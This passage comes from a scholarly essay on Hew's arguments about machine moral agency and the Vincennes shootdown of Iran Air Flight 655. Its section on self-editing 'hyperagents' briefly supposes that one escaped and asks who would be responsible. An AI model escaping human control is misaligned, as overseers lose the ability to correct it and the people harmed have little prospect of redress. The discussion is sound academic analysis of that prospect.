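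Hew's argument is stronger when he uses it only to rule out the machine as a responsible party. Robert Sparrow had asked whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the robot should be held responsible for a robot's unauthorised attack. Hew rules out the robot, which leaves a range of cases between a faulty machine that the officer used correctly and a working machine that the officer used wrongly. He also offers his argument as support for the assumption in civil aviation that the human operator has ultimate responsibility for automation, but it supports only part of that assumption. A pilot supplied very few of the autopilot's rules, so tracing their origin gives no reason to hold the pilot responsible rather than the engineers.

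### Why an adult human passes

A reviewer also asked about "an adult human in her 'right mind'", who should count as a moral agent under any sensible test. Hew proposes that she supplies some of her own rules. One of her chains then runs S, S, S and so on without end, so the criterion does not rule her out, whatever her parents and teachers contributed.

He stipulates this, but he doesn't make the same allowance for self-modifying code, which he splits into a part that changes and a part that stays fixed. We could split the woman in the same way. Let S be her present habits and convictions, and S′ the mechanisms in her brain through which she acquired them. She did not design those mechanisms. They came from her genes and early upbringing, and so from her parents, who are humans outside the chain. If parents count as suppliers, she fails the test, and so does everyone else. Hew warns against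 conditions that only a human could meet by definition, and asks for conditions that don't mention what the agent is made of. His treatment of the adult human comes close to breaking that rule.

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, find the same problem across the whole debate. A condition that excludes machines because someone designed them tends to exclude humans too, and loosening it enough to admit humans makes it difficult to exclude machines.

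Hew could borrow a reply from *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis by Gudmunsen at the University of Leeds. According to the thesis, an agent is not autonomous in an action if the action's "causal source" is something another agent did. The causal source is, roughly, the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to the action. Parents pass on genes selected by chance and evolution, neither of which is an agent. A designer who wanted a different function would have built a machine that behaved differently, so the designer's act is usually the causal source of what the machine does.

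This would let Hew split the woman and the machine in the same way and still reach different verdicts. He would have to give up his simple test, since finding a human on the chain would no longer be enough to decide the case, and he would have to judge how strongly that human shaped the result. He would also have to count a machine that had truly evolved as a moral agent. The thesis accepts that consequence but doubts that present evolutionary methods qualify, because the designer's choices still explain most of what they produce.

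Kenneth Himma's approach avoids the problem by looking at what an agent can do now. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, quote his definition of a moral agent as one that can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Himma also requires consciousness, which Hew finds ambiguous, noting that Himma counts cats as conscious. Hew would first check whether outside humans drive all of a system's behaviour, and set further thresholds only if they did not. This order is practical because it is easier to find out who wrote a program than whether it feels anything. But Himma's list does give a reason to treat the woman differently from the spam filter, since she can deliberate.

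### Agents that rewrite themselves

In 2014 Hew wrote that in every example of self-modifying code so far, the section that made the changes stayed fixed. That is no longer true. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is a coding agent that improves by editing its own code, though its designers handcrafted one step of the process. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that limit by merging the agent that does the task with the "meta agent" that modifies it. The resulting program can edit all of itself, including the procedure for making edits. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with earlier methods for improving an agent's prompts, which relied on an algorithm that researchers wrote and that did not change as the agent learned.

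Whether Hew's criterion rules out a hyperagent depends on how we count systems. Suppose we treat every edited version as a new system. The researchers wrote version 0, version 0 wrote version 1, and so on up to version 50. The chain from version 50 leads back to the researchers, so n is 50 and the criterion rules the hyperagent out. Fifty generations are no different from one, as Hew illustrates with a mousetrap at the end of a long line of machines.

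If we treat the hyperagent as one program that lasts through its edits, as we treat a person who changes her mind, then it is one of its own suppliers. Its chain of suppliers never ends, and it meets Hew's criterion for the same reason an adult human does. The adult would fail too if we counted her as a new person each day, because her chain would run back to an infant shaped by her parents. Anything else with a beginning would also have a finite chain if counted this way. Hew never says what makes something the same system over time, so his criterion gives no definite answer about a machine that can edit its own editor.

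Hyperagents more clearly fail Hew's informal standard, the erasure of everything that people originally supplied. A surrounding process selects which candidates to branch from, tests their offspring and stores them in an archive. Hew excluded evolutionary computing because people specify both how the population grows and how it is culled. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the machine controls the growth, but the culling still follows a process that they set up. The agents also run on language models that people trained, and Hew disqualified neural networks because people train them. Designers have good reason to keep some of this fixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the more open-ended such methods become, the harder it is to make sure that the agent keeps improving and does not degenerate.

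AI-run AI research is easier to classify when a model writes the training code for its successor. The successor is a separate model with its own weights, so it is natural to count each version separately and trace the chain back to the people who built the first one. The chain would be a loop only if the new model rewrote the old one.

A hyperagent that escaped would still have met only one necessary condition for moral agency. It edits itself to do better at its tasks, which requires no grasp of right and wrong. Hew also could not say who is responsible for it, because his procedure identifies the responsible humans only for machines that his criterion has ruled out as moral agents. For a machine in a loop, he says that responsibility "has been redirected into an infinite loop". That would leave a victim with little prospect of redress. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf have a better answer, in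 a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote. They argue that the designer is still responsible even if nobody can any longer discern the designer's intentions in the machine, because the constraints that the designer set did much to steer its transformation.

### Later use of the paper

Crossref, the registry in which publishers record citations, listed a modest 36 citations of the paper in April 2026, or about three a year. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the arguments for and against such machines without citing Hew. They credit a very similar argument to Amanda Sharkey, who wrote in 2017 that humans always intervene at some point in a machine's creation or training and so cannot offload their responsibility onto it.

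Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, cites Hew's paper for the idea that full moral agency requires "self-determination of rules". Graff also lists Hew among the sceptics about machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions. Graff remarks that it isn't always clear whether these sceptics deny only that a machine can be a full moral agent, or also that it can reliably do the right thing. Hew says that machines following an ethical principle their programmers gave them are not moral agents however well they perform, but he does not dispute that they might perform well.

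Others have since argued for a similar conclusion on different grounds. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) starts from Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever finish running, known as the halting problem. He infers that we can never be certain a machine will reach a decision on a moral question, such as whether a drone should still strike after the situation changes. We cannot be certain that a person will reach a decision either, so it is doubtful that this distinguishes machines from people. If the argument succeeded, it would apply more widely than Hew's, because it would cover even a program that had written all its own rules.

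## The 2016 argument that command systems can undermine a commander's moral agency

In 2014 Hew argued that humans hold all the responsibility for a machine. Two years later he asked whether a human can always bear that responsibility, and how the design of a command and control system (the people, displays, sensors and links through which a commander directs forces) could stop the commander from being a moral agent. He approached this through a famous thought experiment about a man in a closed room.

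### The commander in the Chinese Room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published the Chinese Room argument against "Strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind in the same sense that people do. In Hew's retelling, a man called John sits in a room with baskets of cards, each bearing a Chinese symbol. John knows no Chinese. When cards arrive through one slot, he uses an English rulebook to choose which cards to push out through another in reply. Even if the rulebook is so good that his replies are always right, John still doesn't understand Chinese, and he is doing just what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for a mind. Philosophers call this way of working "syntactic", because John goes by the shapes of the symbols and not by their meanings.

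Hew puts a military commander in John's place. The room becomes a headquarters or a warship's operations room, symbols on an electronic map replace the incoming cards, and a control panel replaces the output slot. In his sample rule, the commander sets a flag to "true" if a certain symbol moves inside a circle. Someone could follow that rule without knowing that the symbol represented an aircraft and the circle a missile's range. Hew thinks the comparison holds for rules learned by rote, and even more strongly for habit, though he doesn't expect commanders to consult a rulebook.

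The comparison also depends on the kind of sensor that feeds the map. Hew calls a video camera an "extended human sensor", because it shows people a scene much as they would see it from the camera's position. He calls radar an "object-inferencing sensor", because an algorithm infers that an object is present when enough of the radio energy sent out by the radar bounces back from one place. The commander sees only a symbol for the inferred object, and the inference may be wrong. Hew confines his argument to object-inferencing sensors, which are common in air defence because radar reaches further than cameras.

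Hew therefore only partly agrees with Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est, who argued in 2010 that we cannot reasonably hold "cubicle warriors", the remote operators of military robots, responsible for what they do. He agrees about an operator who works solely from symbols stripped of their meaning, but a drone pilot watching live video of a house is not in that position.

### Two conditions

Hew proposes two necessary conditions for a commander to be a moral agent. The first, which we can call the meaning condition, is that the commander must handle information at the level of meaning. Hew takes moral agency to require a mind and more, so John at his cards is not a moral agent if he lacks a mind. Otherwise, Hew says, we would have to credit mousetraps and thermostats with moral agency.

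The other condition is that a commander who works from symbols must be able to check whether they are true, and whether the orders he enters will have the effects the display shows. In practice, he must be able to confirm that a sensor works and that people are using it in a way that trials or simulations have shown to give correct results. Hew gives the example of unusual atmospheric conditions. A commander may understand every word on the screen and still not meet this condition, so Hew does not claim to deduce it from the Chinese Room.

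Hew compares the two conditions with Aristotle's two excuses, compulsion and ignorance. He argues that John acts under compulsion because the "moving principle" behind his actions is a rulebook he did not write. A commander is accountable for his ignorance if he could test the radar and chooses not to, but not if its designers gave him no way to test it.

The comparison with compulsion is weaker than the one with ignorance. Unlike John, who contributes nothing to his rulebook, a commander often contributes a good deal to his own rules and habits, and Aristotle thought people were partly responsible for their own characters. A captain who has drilled himself to fire whenever a symbol crosses a line has supplied some of the moving principle of his action.

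Hew simply accepts Searle's conclusion, which many philosophers reject. Their best-known reply, which Searle discussed in the same 1980 article, is that John does not understand Chinese but the whole system of John, rulebook and cards does. This reply does little to weaken Hew's argument, because he is asking about John, and both sides agree that John doesn't understand Chinese.

The larger problem is that a lack of mind does not follow from this. John has a mind, since he reads English, follows instructions and could put down the cards and ask what they were for. A commander working by rote knows even more, including that he commands weapons and that the symbols may stand for people. If he fires without understanding what is in front of him, it would be more accurate to call him ignorant of what he is doing, and we would then have to ask whether he could have known better. The meaning condition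 therefore adds little to the checking condition.

### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Two missiles hit the airliner seven minutes after takeoff. Captain Will Rogers believed he was firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter.

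Hew first supposed that the layout of the ship's Combat Information Center had caused the captain and crew to process information purely syntactically. He dropped this claim as almost impossible to establish, because it would require knowing what was going on in other people's minds. He argued instead that receivers on the *Vincennes* sometimes failed to recover the meaning of messages. People and machines pass on information by turning meaning into symbols, which Hew calls "down conversion", and the receiver has to recover the meaning by "up conversion". The new claim is easier to support, but it no longer shows that anyone aboard ended up like John in the room. Hew says only that people may slip into handling symbols mindlessly, perhaps briefly and unintentionally.

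He illustrates the claim with two mistakes. One involves the identification friend or foe system, which sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft and receives a coded reply. The airliner gave a "Mode III" reply, which is normal for a civilian aircraft. At 10:20, three minutes into the flight, an operator also saw a "Mode II" reply of the kind that Iranian F-14s used, and announced a possible F-14. Hew suggests that the system was still sending signals to the area around the airport when this reply appeared beside the airliner's symbol, but he calls this plausible speculation that was never officially confirmed.

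The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is firmer than that. It concluded that the operator had attached the reply to the wrong aircraft. He had selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies had to be moved by hand and stayed near the airport. Which aircraft replied remains conjecture. The investigators suggested a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal could have reached the ship because layers of air near the sea were trapping radio waves and carrying them further than usual. Hew does not mention this effect, though it is a good example of the atmospheric conditions his checking condition covers.

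The mistake may not have changed the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the report that without the F-14 label the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

Hew's other case concerns a track number, the label that ships on a data link use to refer to the same contact. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS *Sides* labelled it 4131. The cruiser's computer identified the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. According to Rogers, he later asked "What is 4474 doing?", and somebody typed in the number. By then it belonged to another aircraft, far away over the Gulf of Oman. Hew compares this to a "dangling pointer", a programming error in which a stored address leads to whatever now occupies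 that place in memory.

The most detailed account is *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis by an American air force officer, Dotterway (1992). Drawing on interviews with Rogers, she writes that the second aircraft was an American A-6 attack jet, to which another ship had assigned 4474 by coincidence. Nothing alerted the cruiser's operators when the computer changed a number. The operator could also have selected the airliner's symbol on the screen, which would have brought up the right aircraft whatever its number. This fits Hew's account well, because the captain meant "the aircraft coming towards us", but the number no longer referred to that aircraft and the person who received it had no reason to notice.

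The official timeline supports part of the story. At 10:22 one console operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and saw an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. But the evidence that the captain asked his question is his own later account. The investigators also found that no track crossover occurred on the link, because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. That doesn't rule out confusion over the old number, 4474.

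### The false descent

The track number matters because of an error that has never been fully explained. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, his crew told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings show that the aircraft kept climbing until the missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Investigators attributed the crew's reports mainly to stress and what they called "scenario fulfillment", in which one operator, convinced that he was tracking an F-14, unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack.

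Dotterway thought that the crew had been reading the A-6's figures. She plotted the heights they remembered and found that many fell along a descending line, which passed close to the figures for track 4474. Two crew members also remembered a speed of about 450 knots, which matches the A-6 much better than the airliner's 380. But she had first removed the memories that agreed with the airliner's true path and some others that seemed out of place, so the neatness of the remaining line proves little. The timing also fits poorly, because track 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds after the operator looked it up, and so had probably gone before most of the reports of a descent reached the captain. Rogers told her that the number was only one piece of the puzzle. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, accepts the mix-up as fact in *The Fog of War*, which is more than the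 evidence allows.

The US Department of Defense investigators offered another possibility, also conjectural, that would have suited Hew's argument better than either of his own cases. The operator may have called out the aircraft's falling range, and listeners may have mistaken the bare numbers for its altitude. Speaking a number without its unit or label is the simplest form of down conversion.

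Scenario fulfilment, however, is a problem for Hew's argument. He wants systems that keep commanders thinking about meaning, and he approves of research by the psychologist Gary Klein on how experienced decision makers test a contact by trying to build a plausible story around it. The *Vincennes* crew had a plausible story, because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and the contact had not responded to repeated radio warnings. If the investigators were right, this story led people to misread correct figures, and someone mechanically copying down the altitude would have done better than someone who thought he understood it. The investigators also judged that the captain might not have fired if he had relied solely on the data in the ship's command and decision system.

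Commander David Carlson of the *Sides* shows how a good story can help. According to Cox, Carlson noted that the aircraft was climbing, gave off no signals typical of an F-14 and did not react when his ship aimed its missile radar at it. He concluded that it was an airliner. Carlson was looking at symbols from similar sensors, though his task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship. He kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had a better picture. The cruiser lacked a way for a doubt to reach its captain in time, a problem that fits Hew's checking condition more closely than his meaning condition.

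### A mistake or a loss of moral agency?

A person who dials an old telephone number and reaches a stranger has made a mistake, but nobody would say he had stopped being a moral agent. The operator who typed 4474 seems to be in the same position, because he knew the digits stood for an aircraft and reached the wrong one.

Hew could apply his definition strictly, so that a person can have moral agency for one action and lack it for the next. A commander would then briefly lose his agency whenever he made a blameless mistake, and Hew's thesis would become the more modest one that a bad command system can give its users a good excuse. That thesis is still useful to designers, but Hew hardly needs the Chinese Room to support it.

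Hew's checking condition leads to different conclusions about different people aboard. Rogers's main air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on a screen in front of him. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wanted to send the adviser a letter of censure for passing on the false reports without looking. Crowe opposed the censure, arguing that nobody can double-check every report in battle, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. On Hew's reading of Aristotle, the adviser was accountable for his ignorance because he could have taken care. Rogers was watching large displays that could not show altitude in real time. US Department of Defense investigators estimated that he had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. Hew needs to specify how quickly a check must work, since nobody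 on the ship could have used a test that took ten minutes.

Rogers had also helped create the conditions in which he made his decision. He had signed the ship's battle orders that January, and for the Gulf he moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, leaving an inexperienced one at the usual post. Crist thought this had removed a double check on reports, though he did not think Rogers could have foreseen it. Cox adds that Rogers had taken the ship into Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, and that some fellow officers believed his own aggressiveness had got him into trouble. Aristotle makes the same argument about the drunk man. Hew considers only the information available in the room during the crisis, so he leaves out how the commander came to be in that situation.

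### From data loss to design

The idea of down conversion resembles Hew's 2009 warning that processing sensor data permanently discards detail. He does not cite the earlier paper in 2016, so the connection is an inference. The problem also differs slightly, because the 2009 warning concerned lost information, while in both *Vincennes* cases the information survived but became attached to the wrong thing.

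Hew's 2009 remedy was to have machines handle the raw data so that people could work with conclusions such as "hostile". The checking condition implies that those people must also be able to trace a conclusion back to the measurements behind it.

Hew recommends that ethicists keep a "Moral View" of a system while engineers design it, recording which design choices might undermine somebody's moral agency. He models it on the "Human Views" in which ergonomists record what a design will demand of its users. It would list object-inferencing sensors that the commander cannot check, and points where meaning becomes symbols. On the *Vincennes*, such a record might have listed the identification equipment that did not follow the selected aircraft. After the disaster, the investigators recommended finding a way to make it do so, and considering altitude readings for the large displays. Both are ordinary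 engineering changes whose value is clear without a theory of moral agency, but the theory adds a reason to look for such problems before an accident. Hew says that he has identified a hazard but has not shown that any particular measure would remove it.

### Who is responsible if the commander is not?

In the 2014 paper, Hew traced a machine's rules back to the humans who supplied them and held those humans responsible. If a commander can become part of the system, one of the people meant to bear that responsibility no longer does. The two papers are consistent, because the designers, builders and officials who put the commander in that position are still there, and Hew suggests that responsibility might pass to them. But he says he knows of no established procedure for dividing it, and asks those who authorise such systems to acknowledge that. The designers may have excuses of their own,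 since the engineer who decided how the identification equipment worked knew nothing about Flight 655. If those excuses are also good, there is a responsibility gap even though humans were involved at every stage.

In Hew's sketch of a possible procedure, a system would be "accountable at all times" if we could say at any moment who was responsible for its actions and in what shares. The shares might depend on which parts of the system each person can inspect or change, and on how often each can intervene. On the *Vincennes*, the captain held fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away and had to decide again, in a hurry, at about ten. The operator could reset his equipment several times during the flight, and its designers had had years to work on it. Hew does not weight these factors or say whether more opportunity to intervene always means more blame.

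*Robot-enabled warfare*, the Australian Army Research Centre post in which Hew summarised his 2014 argument, also leaves the question open. He compares the uncertain split of responsibility between a robot's builders and its users with that between the makers and users of firearms. The post is mainly about improvised explosive devices, which Hew says soldiers are reluctant to recognise as robots. An artillery shell with a tripwire senses and acts without waiting for a human, as his mousetrap does. It is very poor at close combat, but it only has to hold the soldiers' attention while the people who planted it carry out their plans. Hew says that such machines still have a human "on" the loop, which usually means someone who supervises and can step in. The term does not fit well when the bomber has left, but he is responsible because he planted the bomb, whether or not he can still stop it.

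Crossref listed no citations of the 2016 paper in April 2026, though it counts only the references that publishers supply. Others have since raised the same problem about artificial intelligence that recommends targets or courses of action. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that agency in such work is "distributed", meaning that it arises from the interaction between people and machines and can lie more with either. A human who must approve each strike may have only a nominal role, especially under pressure, when people tend to defer to a machine's output. Her spectrum describes a hurried operations room better than Hew's binary distinction between being a moral agent and not being one. But Bode uses "agency" to mean the capacity to choose and act, which is not enough to deserve blame, so having some of this agency would not make a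 machine blameworthy.

Filler argues the opposite in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter on military command. Filler holds that technology never takes responsibility away from commanders, though they may surrender it. On this view, acting on an algorithm's output without questioning it is no different from opening fire on an unverified report, and a commander should not use a system whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict in the conditions at hand. US Navy regulations already make a captain answer for a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep. Filler's approach ensures that somebody is always answerable, which Hew's account does not. However, being answerable because of one's job is different from deserving blame. A navy can reasonably remove a captain for a disaster on her ship even if the fault lay in a display she could not check.
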